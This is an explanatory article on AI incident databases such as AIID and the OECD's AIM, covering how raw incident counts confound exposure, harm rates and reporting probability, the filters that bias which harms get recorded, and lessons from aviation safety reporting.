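# Counterfactual baselines and selection bias in AI incident databases

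## What AI incident databases count and what a count cannot show

An AI incident database is a public collection of reports about events in which an AI system played some part in a harm, such as a robotaxi crash, a wrongful arrest after a false face match, or a scam with a cloned voice. Developers and researchers use these databases to learn how AI systems fail. Journalists and policy analysts also use them to judge whether AI is becoming more dangerous, but the databases lack most of the information needed for that. They don't record how often people used a system without trouble, how much of the same harm would have happened without it, or which harms it prevented. They are also subject to selection bias, because some harms are much more likely than others to be included.

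### The two main databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened to the public at the end of 2020. The Responsible AI Collaborative, which was chartered for the purpose, runs it. Its founders took transport as their model, particularly the US Federal Aviation Administration and the federal record of fatal road crashes. They wanted developers to be able to look up earlier failures and avoid repeating them. US law obliges the aviation industry to report incidents, but no such duty existed for AI. The AIID's *Initial Collection Methodology* therefore says the database holds "public incidents", meaning those notable enough for the popular or research press. The first batch came from links that two researchers had gathered and from a series of Google searches in which an assistant went through the top three pages of results.

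AIID's short definition of an incident is "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated." McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, explain how editors apply it. An allegation is enough, so an entry does not establish that the AI caused anything. Near misses, which could have caused harm but did not, also qualify. General warnings do not qualify, and editors file them separately as "issues". For example, an article on the risks that deepfakes pose to internet relationships did not count as an incident because it lacked a specific example.

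The other database is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. An OECD expert group on AI incidents started it, with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. AIM is meant to track incidents in real time and give policymakers an evidence base, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Human editors decide what enters AIID, but AIM is almost entirely automated. A news platform groups articles into events, and language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news.

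AIM's definition comes from Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*. An incident is an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights or of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
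- harm to property, communities or the environment

A hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident, and Perset and Aranda include near misses in this category. An attack that defenders stop in time can thus be an incident in AIID and a hazard in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM). The hazard category also covers much more than near misses. In early December 2026, the newest hazards in AIM included an AI-driven cyberattack on two Greek ministries that did no damage, Elon Musk's warning that AI could end humanity, and the Greek prime minister's talk to students about deepfakes.

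The sizes differ accordingly. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found 1,460 incidents in AIID in spring 2026, against 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM. Both have grown since. AIM listed about 19,565 entries at the start of December, a figure that lumps incidents and hazards together. AIID's editors added 148 incident IDs from May to July, as its lead editor reports in Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, which would bring the total to roughly 1,600. (ID numbers on the site were nearing 1,700 by September. They are labels and do not give the number of incidents held.)

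The number of distinct harmful events may differ from these totals. In September 2026, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, pooled AIID, AIM and a third collection, the AIAAIC Repository. They used language models to remove AIM records in which no harm had occurred and to merge records of the same event. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 2,872 came from AIID and AIAAIC and 6,129 from AIM alone. The cleaned total for all three databases was lower than the number of incidents AIM alone had listed in the spring.

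Even a clean list has no uniform unit of counting. One AIID entry from the summer of 2026 covers an automated moderation system that reportedly banned more than 8,000 Discord users wrongfully. Two other entries each cover a single Florida scam in which fraudsters used AI-generated pictures of a missing dog to ask its owners for vet fees.

### Three quantities inside one count

Annual totals from AIID can rise even if AI systems become steadily safer, as long as people use them a great deal more. Writers nonetheless regularly use these totals as a measure of danger. In TIME, Booth (2026) wrote that AI's potential to cause harm had become clearer, citing a 50% year-over-year rise in reported incidents from 2022 to 2024. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, an annual report, for 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It treats the rise, perhaps correctly,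 as a sign that deployment is outrunning safety assurance.

Mengesha and colleagues name three things that a raw count mixes together: how much people use the systems, how often a use leads to harm, and how readily harms get reported. In symbols,

$$C = E \times h \times p$$

where

- $C$ is the recorded count, the number of incidents a database holds for a given harm and period;
- $E$ is exposure, the number of opportunities for the harm to occur, such as miles driven or conversations held;
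- $h$ is the harm rate, the number of harms per unit of exposure;
- $p$ is the recording probability, the chance that a harm which occurred ends up in the database.

Suppose that in one year people hold a million conversations of some risky kind with a chatbot, that one in a thousand ends in harm, and that 5% of the harms reach the database. There are 1,000 harms and 50 entries. The next year people hold three million such conversations, and the press has become interested, so 10% of harms now reach the database. The count comes in at 100. Since the count has doubled, exposure has tripled and the recording probability has doubled,

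$$\frac{h_2}{h_1} = \frac{C_2/C_1}{(E_2/E_1)\,(p_2/p_1)} = \frac{2}{3 \times 2} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The harm rate has fallen by two-thirds, from one in 1,000 conversations to one in 3,000, while the total number of harms has stayed at 1,000 a year. A reader who saw only the database's counts for the two years would conclude that things had become twice as bad. If exposure and recording had stayed constant, that reader would be right that the rate had doubled. The same counts fit both cases, and nothing in the database can be used to distinguish them.

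The equation is an idealisation because it assumes that every entry is a real harm and that no harm appears twice. Where duplicates are common, $p$ is closer to the number of entries per harm and can exceed one. For example, Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for US cases of chatbots and self-harm and found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case was left for 2024 and three for 2025.

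The probability that an incident is recorded can also jump because one person searches harder. At least 15 of the 148 IDs that AIID added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton explains that reports of manipulated media around an election there prompted a search through older local coverage for incidents that foreign outlets had missed. Although the search improved the record, it made the count less comparable with others, and Atherton warns against using such clusters to measure how often harms occurred.

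At least one plausible real case resembles the invented example, with more use and a lower rate. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US users seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm had about 4 million conversations with chatbots in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. By their estimate, the conversations in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. That is an increase of two thirds, but their share of the total fell by nearly half. These estimates are rough because they rely heavily on OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT, extrapolated to its competitors. Whether harm went up or down depends on whether one measures the total or the rate, and the incident counts could not have supplied either.

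According to AIM's own site, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news even as they seem to attract more attention. This share is only a partial correction because it adjusts for the volume of AI coverage, not the volume of AI use. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* carefully presents its results as patterns of media coverage.

### The cells that stay empty

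Knowing $E$ and $p$ would give the harm rate with AI, but showing whether the AI made anything worse also requires the harm rate without it. Epidemiologists use a four-cell table for this kind of problem. Here is one for an imaginary city with 100,000 robotaxi trips and 100,000 comparable trips by human drivers, where half of all robotaxi crashes reach an incident database.

| | Harm | No harm |
|---|---|---|
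| AI used | 20 crashes, of which the database holds 10 | 99,980 trips, none in the database |
| AI not used | 50 crashes, none in the database | 99,950 trips, none in the database |

The database contains half of the events in the top left cell. AIID would add a few near misses from the top right, but these are harms that almost happened with the AI, not harms the AI averted. Robotaxis in this city crash at 40% of the human rate, but someone who saw only the ten entries could not discover this, because the entries would be the same whether human drivers had crashed five times or five hundred times.

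Prevented harms, which would have occurred without the AI but did not occur with it, are even harder to see. They belong in the top right cell, where each one is a trip that the passenger completed without incident. Better reporting cannot add them to a database because there is no event to report.

Four terms follow from the table, and the rest of the subject depends on them.

The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people or tasks if nobody had used the AI, and no one can observe it. For the robotaxi passengers, it is the same 100,000 trips with human drivers.

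A baseline is a measured rate that stands in for the counterfactual. In the example, the baseline is the human drivers' rate of 50 crashes per 100,000 trips. It is a good substitute only to the extent that the two sets of trips are alike in roads, weather and time of day.

Causal attribution is the judgement of whether the AI caused a particular harm, and how likely it is to have done so. It concerns single cases, whereas a baseline concerns rates. Neither AIID's term "implicated" nor AIM's "directly or indirectly" establishes whether the AI caused the harm. For example, if another car hits a robotaxi from behind while it waits at a red light, the robotaxi has been in a crash, but a human driver in the same spot would also have been hit.

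Net harm is the harm that occurs with the AI minus the harm that would have occurred without it. If a city's robotaxis have 20 crashes and a sound baseline puts the number without them at 50, net harm is 20 − 50 = −30 crashes, a net reduction of 30. That figure does not show how many crashes the AI caused or prevented. If 15 of the 20 would also have happened under human drivers, the AI caused 5 crashes and prevented 35. If none of the 20 would have happened, it caused 20 and prevented 50. Net harm is the same in both cases, but a regulator or the victims of the 20 crashes might care a great deal about the difference.

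Mengesha and colleagues accept that a full analysis has to consider net harm. Their own method stops at harm per unit of exposure.

### What a count can still do

A count can prove that a kind of harm occurs, and one confirmed case is enough. For example, AIID has an entry on a lawyer in *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines* who was sanctioned after the court identified citation errors from ChatGPT. The case shows that this failure is possible and has reached a courtroom, even if we don't know how many lawyers use ChatGPT or how often lawyers made citation errors before it existed. AIID's founders wanted a record of problems that developers could learn from, and the database serves that purpose without a denominator.

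A count of distinct, confirmed cases also gives a lower bound. If a database holds 40 such cases of some harm, at least 40 occurred. The raw number of entries may not be a lower bound, because entries include allegations and duplicates. Mengesha and colleagues argue that so many harms go unreported that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably falls below the true number for most kinds of harm. This seems right for widespread, private harms. The argument is weaker for rare, spectacular harms such as fatal robotaxi crashes, because the press may cover nearly every case and a few duplicates could push the count above the true number.

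The lower bound can also be very loose. For 2025, AIID held six individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts that matched the chatbot question, compared with an estimated 4 million conversations in which a chatbot responded badly. The two figures measure different levels of severity, since most of those conversations presumably led to nothing as grave. But knowing of six cases does very little to narrow down the number of serious outcomes, which could lie anywhere between six and 4 million.

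The lower bound also doesn't apply to net harm. Ten confirmed crashes in the imaginary city show that robotaxis crashed at least ten times, but the city still had 30 fewer crashes than it would have had without robotaxis.

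## How a harm reaches a database and which harms are left out

Mengesha and colleagues treat the path from a harm to a database entry as a funnel with six filters. Someone has to notice the harm (detection), connect it with an AI system (attribution), write it down (recording) and tell people about it (disclosure). A contributor or a program then has to find the report (capture), and the event has to fit the database's definition (scope). The recording probability $p$ is the chance that a harm passes all six filters. It varies enormously, from kinds of harm that pass nearly every filter to kinds that fail most of them.

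### The six filters

Some harms are hard to detect because they show up only when many people's results are compared. Suppose a lender's credit-scoring model gives lower scores to everyone in certain postcodes. Each applicant would see only their own refusal. One incident in the pooled collection of Allmendinger and colleagues comes from a study in which researchers tested five companies' speech recognition systems on comparable recordings. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. A user might have noticed a bad transcript without knowing that other people were getting better ones.

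For a harm to be recorded, someone also has to recognise that AI played a part. The victim of a phone scam may never learn that the voice was synthetic. The International Monetary Fund linked the plunge in Japanese and US shares on August 5, 2024 to algorithmic trading, but Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok found no entry for it in the existing AI incident database (*Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*). It may be missing because most people saw an ordinary market fall and didn't connect it to AI. It could equally be missing because editors might doubt that every trading algorithm is AI.

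Even a recognised failure may leave no lasting record, though regulated industries tend to keep one. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time, official investigators published enough for a researcher to identify 24 separate sources of risk. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) write in *From Incidents to Insights* that most AIID incidents have no such investigation behind them. In an unregulated business, the operator may replace a faulty model before anyone has identified what went wrong.

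A record then has to reach somebody who will make it public. Companies have reasons to keep quiet, governments may suppress terrorism-related incidents for security reasons, and attackers do not announce their failed attempts. Legal duties to report often don't help, because the reports need not be made public. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, who have no mandate to publish the reports. California's law on frontier AI covers only a few developers and the most serious events, and it does not require public disclosure either.

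Whether a harm is recorded depends on which sources a database uses. Richards and colleagues believe that only a very small fraction of the AI incidents in the media reach AIID, and that nearly all of those come from English-language reports. The harm must also be in scope. Databases record events, so a slow harm with no date and no identifiable victim may not qualify, even if someone has described it well.

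Harms are most likely to enter a database when they are sudden, novel and unmistakably linked to AI, and when their victims speak English and have the means to complain. Mengesha and colleagues cite a US chatbot whose shocking output goes viral and a fatal autonomous vehicle crash that a regulator investigates. Cases of algorithmic bias that victims take to court have a middling chance of being recorded. Harm from a credit-scoring model has almost no chance, particularly in a country where the press doesn't publish in English.

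### Why the losses multiply

A harm must pass every filter to enter the database, so the share of harms included is the product of the pass rates. Each rate is the share of harms reaching a filter that pass it. Mengesha and colleagues sort harms only into high, moderate and low chances of inclusion, so the rates in this table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Filter | Dramatic harm | Diffuse harm |
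|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Attribution | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Recording | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Disclosure | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Capture | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 |
| Share that enters the database | 29% | 0.12% |

Together, the filters make the dramatic harm 243 times as likely as the diffuse harm to enter the database, although the largest difference at any single filter, attribution, is a factor of four and a half. If the database held equal numbers of each, the diffuse harm would be 243 times as common in the world.

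A better search of the news would still miss nearly all cases of the diffuse harm. If the database captured every published report, the share of cases it recorded would rise from 0.12% to 0.6%, because the other 99.4% never reach publication. Those cases are lost earlier, among victims, operators and officials, where a database's editors have little influence.

### How AIID and AIM collect reports

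AIID relies on people's submissions, and editors review each one. By spring 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and the rest from an unknown number of anonymous ones. Most contributors the editors have asked submit articles they happen to come across, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation tools to search foreign news.

A few people submit most of the reports. Richards and colleagues analysed the 962 incidents in AIID in March 2025 and found that a handful of submitters had sent in hundreds of reports each, while most had sent one. The most prolific were current or former editors. The topics these people follow can therefore affect which incidents are recorded, as with the search through Kosovo's local news. Richards and colleagues suspect this also happened with the seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system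 that locates gunfire from sound, because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports.

The same habits affect the number of reports attached to each incident, which ranged from 1 to 58. AIID's founders hoped this number would indicate public interest, but a single submitter often files most of the reports on an incident. One submitter told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for articles when new ones no longer added anything interesting or when they ran out of time. A high number does show plenty of coverage, but a low one might mean either that the press ignored the incident or that the submitter ran out of time, so the number can't be used to rank incidents by media attention.

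AIM's automated collection has different faults. It processes news in a rolling four-day window, so articles about one event that appear further apart may become separate entries. Coverage of a serious harm often continues for months or years, as lawsuits and longer analyses follow the first reports, so one harm can produce several entries. AIM also picks up composite stories, which discuss a pattern across many cases rather than a single event.

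Removing duplicates takes judgement. Allmendinger and colleagues looked for matches among records up to 45 days apart. They told their language model to keep records separate when in doubt, because wrongly merging two records erases an incident, while missing a match only leaves a duplicate. The rule is sensible, but their total of 9,001 incidents probably still includes some duplicates. AIID can undercount incidents instead, because its editors sometimes group closely related events under one title.

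### A comparison with California's collision reports

Self-driving cars allow a rare comparison between a news-based record and a compulsory one. Companies that test autonomous vehicles on California's public roads must report any collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and face penalties if they don't. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these reports with AIID's self-driving incidents month by month. It gives the overlap as 85 months, but its stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. AIID recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions.

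They first measured the correlation between the two series, which was 0.123 on a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no linear relationship. Squaring this shows that a linear relationship with one series can account for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. A delay in news coverage could explain the mismatch, so they also shifted the series against each other by up to six months. The strongest correlation was 0.199, with AIID two months behind, and none of the shifts gave a statistically significant result.

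Next they sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", first using AIID's incidents and then using California's collisions. The phases matched in 15.3% of months. Some matches would occur by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this: it is zero when agreement is no better than chance and one when it is perfect. Chance alone would have produced 9.7% agreement here, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.153 - 0.097}{1 - 0.097} = 0.062$$

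Part of this mismatch follows from the method. AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in a phase called "no evidenced occurrence". No month of the California series fell into that phase, so those 46 months could not match. Even in the other 39, the phases agreed only about a third of the time.

The last comparison used an algorithm to detect changepoints, the dates when the typical level of a series shifts. It found three in AIID and five in the California reports. Two coincided, in February 2021 and November 2024.

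One of the changepoints that appears in the California data but not in AIID fell in August 2023. Two months later, a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck and dragged a pedestrian, and the company suspended its operations. Cruise's reported collisions dropped from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. In AIID, self-driving incidents were slightly more frequent in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. That rise could easily be chance, but AIID showed no drop comparable to the fall in Cruise's collisions. Abraham and colleagues attribute the difference to a burst of media coverage.

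It is hard to say how much of this is due to biased reporting, because the two records cover different sets of events. California's reports include minor bumps, but only from companies testing autonomous vehicles in that state. AIID's 75 self-driving incidents come from many places and include near misses and Tesla crashes in which a human was supposed to be supervising. They also include allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance features, and a case in which the Waze app gave bad directions during a wildfire. The two series might correlate poorly even if the press covered every event that qualified for either. Later in their paper, Abraham and colleagues exclude Teslas and incidents outside California, but only for a qualitative reading. A cleaner test would apply that filter first and then check, collision by collision, which of California's reports also appear in AIID.

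California's file held 793 collision reports. Even if all 75 AIID incidents had been California collisions, which they were not, AIID would have covered fewer than one in ten of those reports. This rough upper limit means that most small collisions never reach the database, even in a heavily covered industry.

### What companies tell their investors

If companies regularly disclosed their own AI failures, the databases would depend less on journalists. US securities law gives listed companies a reason to do so, since they must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would think important. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 AIID incidents since 2019 to 21 US-listed companies, then searched the relevant company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after each incident.

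Only four of the 307 incidents (1.3%) were identifiable in those filings. For another three, the company mentioned a lawsuit or other legal consequence without properly describing the incident. In 278 cases, the filings contained general language about the same kind of technology or harm, but nothing about what had happened. To check that their searches had not missed anything, Chincholikar and Chawla also read all the relevant filings for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found no further disclosures.

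The incidents that did appear mostly involved large sums or formal legal proceedings. Zillow, a property company, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise. This is roughly what one would expect, because the filings are meant to inform investors, and a harm to a member of the public may cost the company very little. Chincholikar and Chawla caution that the missing incidents do not show that anyone broke the law.

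Allmendinger and colleagues found that, across all three databases, the companies themselves had reported 33 of 1,901 incidents (1.7%). AIID's editors try to tag official responses from developers and deployers, but Richards and colleagues found that 97% of the reports with this tag did not meet AIID's own definition, often because they described how victims or politicians had reacted. The companies responsible seem to disclose very few harms on their own initiative.

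The filings studies can't show which harms AIID missed, because Chincholikar and Chawla began with incidents already in AIID and looked for them in the filings. Finding gaps in AIID would require starting with incidents in the filings and checking whether AIID includes them.

### Estimating what two lists both missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists use the same method, capture-recapture, to estimate how many cases of a disease are missing from their records. In principle, it could also be used to estimate how many incidents are missing from incident databases.

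Suppose list A holds 60 harms, list B holds 40, and 24 appear on both. B caught 24 of A's 60, or 40%. If B catches 40% of all harms, and not just of those on A, then its 40 entries imply a total of 100. In general,

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A \times n_B}{m}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the lengths of the lists, $m$ is the number of harms on both and $\hat{N}$ is the estimated total. The two lists together hold 76 different harms, so the estimate is that both missed 24.

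The calculation assumes that being on one list makes a harm no more likely to be on the other. That assumption is badly wrong for databases compiled from the same news. Suppose 1,000 harms occurred, only 100 made the news, and A and B each sampled independently from those 100. They would produce the lists above. If they had sampled independently from all 1,000, they would have shared two or three harms. They share 24, ten times as many, so the estimate is ten times too low. The method correctly estimates how many harms reached the news, but the other 900 have no effect on the calculation.

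The estimate can be too low even as a count of harms in the news, because a famous case is likely to be on both lists and an obscure one on neither. But if researchers fail to recognise that two entries describe the same event, the overlap shrinks and the estimate goes up. The two errors could partly cancel, but researchers couldn't tell from the result whether they had.

A better design would pair a news-based list with one that doesn't depend on the news, such as hospital records, insurance claims or California's collision reports. The two lists still wouldn't be fully independent, because a serious crash is more likely than a minor one both to produce an insurance claim and to attract a reporter.

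It is unclear whether anyone has tried capture-recapture on AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 1993 epidemiology paper about the method as one inspiration for their framework, but they estimate harms by other means. Allmendinger and colleagues did much of the groundwork when they linked the records of three databases for a different purpose. A capture-recapture estimate would also require knowing how many of the 2,872 incidents from AIID and AIAAIC were also in AIM. Because all three databases rely heavily on the media, the result would best be read as an estimate of how many AI harms reached the news.

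### When trends survive the bias

These biases may not matter if one only wants to know whether harms are increasing or decreasing. Mengesha and colleagues argue that stable biases cancel when one compares two periods, as long as the measurement method stays the same. They are right mathematically. If a database records the same share of harms in both years, whether 1% or 0.12%, and its count doubles, then harms have doubled.

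Researchers can hold only their own method constant. The numbers of victims who suspect AI, companies that admit harms and journalists looking for such stories can all change from year to year. Because these changes multiply, a 12% rise in each of the six pass rates for a little-noticed harm almost doubles the count, even if the number of harms stays the same.

Mengesha and colleagues' own case study shows how unstable the bias can be. Their searches of AIM for chatbots and self-harm turned up eight entries per distinct case in 2024 and about 26 in 2025, so most of the nearly tenfold growth in entries came from duplicates and composite stories. AIID gave an even wilder result. When a language model tallied the harms described in the matching entries, the total rose from two in 2024 to somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two composite entries,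 one of which concerned OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The search method was the same for both years. (Mengesha and colleagues' main estimate of the trend did not rest on these counts.)

Databases may also influence the attention they depend on. Abraham and colleagues recount that an AIID blog post called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model", and four days later the Guardian published an article reporting that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Its readers were presumably more likely to suspect a deepfake the next time something seemed off. Abraham and colleagues also found that months with more Google searches for "deepfake" had more recorded deepfake incidents, even after adjusting for time and the availability of deepfake tools. The association was large but not statistically significant.

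Reporting delays also distort trends. According to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), AIID keeps adding incidents to past years. For self-driving incidents, the average gap between event and report was 170 days. The latest year's count is therefore always less complete than those for earlier years, which can hide a rise or make it look like a fall. The remedy is to compare counts taken equally long after each year ends, such as the 2024 count as of April 2025 and the 2025 count as of April 2026.

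Even perfectly stable biases fail to cancel if the mix of harms changes. Take the invented pass rates from the table, and suppose they stay fixed:

| | Dramatic harms | Diffuse harms | All harms | Database entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 29 + 12 = 41 |
| Year 2 | 200 | 5,000 | 5,200 | 58 + 6 = 64 |

The number of harms falls by almost half, while the database count rises by 56%. The count follows the dramatic harms because they make up most of the entries, though they are at most 4% of the harms. Counting dramatic and other harms separately would have given the right trend for each. Separate counts only work if the harms within each category are about equally likely to be recorded. That is not true of a category such as "self-driving incidents", which covers everything from a scraped bumper to a death.

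## What aviation learns from incident reports and how it measures rates

AIID's founders took aviation as a model, but aviation has never relied on incident reports alone. In the US, voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others help explain how things go wrong, but to find out how often, officials need other data, such as accident investigations, flight statistics, radar tracks and onboard recorders.

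### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In October 1974, United Airlines had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of a TWA jet that December, but United shared the lesson only within the company. Sixteen months after the crash, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to collect reports of such incidents from the whole industry. Anyone who works in aviation can report an incident they took part in or saw. NASA runs the system and is not allowed to tell the FAA who filed a report.

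People who file reports also get some protection from punishment, as NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains. If a pilot sends NASA a report within ten days, the FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must have had no other violation in the previous five years. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. This incentive presumably affects what people report, since a pilot who may have broken a rule gains more from filing than one who only noticed a confusing sign.

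A report then goes through several steps:

1. Two analysts, drawn from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, screen it within five working days.
2. If it describes a hazard that somebody should fix, ASRS sends an alert, without names, to an organisation that can fix it.
3. Analysts combine reports of the same event and choose which ones to study in full. They may phone the reporter to clarify details.
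4. They return the part of the form that bears the reporter's name, remove all other identifying details and destroy the original.
5. The finished record goes into a public database.

Fewer than 20% of ASRS reports reach the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. The rest can still lead to alerts, and ASRS had issued 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023. After a 2023 alert about markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots wouldn't mistake a closed area for an active one. One good report can be enough to prompt a fix like this, regardless of how many other pilots the markings had confused.

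### Why accident rates come from other data

The number of reports ASRS receives doesn't measure how dangerous flying is. It rose 22-fold, from about 400 a month in the system's early days to 8,841 a month in 2023. It fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic kept many planes on the ground.

Willingness to report also changes. In 2006 pilots in Kentucky tried to take off from a runway that was too short, and the crash was fatal. ASRS then received a spike in reports of wrong-runway use, its director told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009) concludes that, because reporting is voluntary, the data "cannot be used to generate reliable rate estimates". People often use them for this anyway, and SKYbrary, an online aviation safety reference, warns against it in its entry *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*.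 ASRS's own paper, *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, describes incident reports as "complementary to the data generated by mandatory, statistical, and monitoring systems".

The US has a nearly complete count of civil aviation accidents because Congress has charged the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) with investigating every one. Government statistics on hours flown supply the denominator for accident rates. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) used both to compare kinds of flying from 1989 to 2008. Per hour flown, fatal accidents were more than 33 times as common among air taxis and similar small commercial operators as on scheduled airlines, and more than 91 times as common in general aviation, which is mostly private flying.

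Over the same period, scheduled airlines' flight hours grew by 77%, while the hours of the two riskier groups fell by more than a fifth. The accident rate for all US flying would therefore have fallen even if no kind of flying had become safer. A changing mix can distort the overall rate even when the denominator is good, and the remedy is again to calculate a separate rate for each kind of flying.

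The unit of measurement also affects how safe an airline looks. Suppose two airlines each have one accident per million flights, but one flies one-hour hops and the other ten-hour crossings. They are equally safe per flight, but the long-haul airline looks ten times safer per hour. A passenger choosing how to make a given trip would probably want the per-flight figure, especially if most of the danger lies in taking off and landing.

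Fatal airline accidents are too rare to give much warning of a new danger. Near misses and equipment failures happen far more often, but in the 1990s nobody had a reliable count of most of them.

### NASA's survey of pilots

NASA tried to fill this gap with the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS), which it began in 1997 after a White House commission called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. NAOMS would phone a random sample of pilots and ask what had happened to them, instead of waiting for reports. Its designers ran experiments on how pilots remember events, then tested the questionnaire in 600 interviews.

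The full survey ran from April 2001 to December 2004 and reached 29,882 pilots. Of these, 25,105 took the version for airline pilots and 4,777 took a shorter-lived one for general aviation. Interviewers asked how many hours and flights each pilot had flown, usually in the past 60 days, and how many times the pilot had experienced each event on a long list, such as bird strikes and engine failures. If 1,000 pilots had flown a total of 100,000 hours and had 20 bird strikes, the rate would be two per 10,000 hours. The sample could include pilots who would never have filed a report, so the estimate depends on pilots' memory and candour rather than their willingness to come forward.

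GAO lists among the complications that two pilots in the same cockpit might both report the same bird strike. This would inflate an estimate of the total number of bird strikes, but it should distort the rate much less, because both pilots would also report the hours they had flown together.

NASA spent more than $8 million on the project but shut it down without publishing an analysis. When an Associated Press reporter requested the data, NASA refused, saying that release could "materially affect the public confidence in, and the commercial welfare of," the airlines. According to AviationPros' *Airline Profits Not Valued More Than Safety, NASA Says*, an unnamed person who knew the results said the survey's figures for bird strikes, runway incursions and near midair collisions were at least double those from the government's other systems. At a hearing on October 31, 2007, recorded in the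 House Committee on Science and Technology's *Aviation Safety* (2007), NASA's administrator agreed to release the data by the end of the year. NASA released a redacted version on December 31.

The survey data were much less useful than the dispute over them suggested. The National Research Council committee found that many pilots had reported implausibly large numbers of events, hours or flights, and that many had rounded their answers. The sample contained too many pilots of wide-body jets and too few pilots of small planes. Some questions required information a pilot couldn't have, such as whether an apparent engine failure was really a fault in another component, which only an inspection after the flight would show. The survey could therefore count more engine failures than the FAA did, even if the FAA had missed none. This makes it hard to interpret the claim that pilots had reported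 twice as many events as other systems. Some of the excess was probably due to real underreporting in those systems, but some may have come from the survey's looser definitions.

The worst flaw was in the denominator. The airline survey asked about "commercial" flying, and some respondents evidently included corporate jets. It recorded each pilot's total hours and events, but not the kind of flight on which each event happened. Accident rates differ so much between kinds of flying that a change in the overall rate could have occurred just because the sample included more charter pilots than before. The committee recommended that nobody use the public data to calculate rates or trends.

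GAO judged the survey more favorably than the committee did, calling it a successful proof of concept, though it agreed that the data would need many adjustments. The committee had only the redacted files, in which NASA had grouped dates into years and flight hours into bands, so some of its complaints were about the redaction rather than the survey. Most of the other faults seem fixable. Interviewers could have asked pilots to consult their logbooks, questioned absurd answers during the interview and recorded which aircraft each event involved. The committee considered surveys a valid way to measure such rates.

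### Close encounters near Washington National Airport

Instruments can count events without relying on anyone's memory. The FAA records radar tracks, aircraft broadcast their positions, and many airliners record the collision-avoidance warnings their pilots receive. A disaster in Washington led investigators to compare these records with people's reports.

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines collided over the Potomac River as the jet was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on board the two aircraft died. In the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), investigators gathered the earlier evidence of close calls between planes and helicopters near the airport:

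| Source | What it counted | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| ASRS, 1988–2024 | Reported close calls | 0.9 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports, 2011–2023 | Reported close calls | 2.1 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports, 2013–2024 | Reported close calls | 8.2 |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports, 2020–2024 | Reported close calls | 17.9 |
| Flight recorders, 2021–2024 | Automatic commands to avoid a helicopter | 19.5 |
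| Radar, 2018–2025 | Passes within 500 feet, on two helicopter routes | 67 |
| Radar, 2021–2024 | Passes within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 4,681 |

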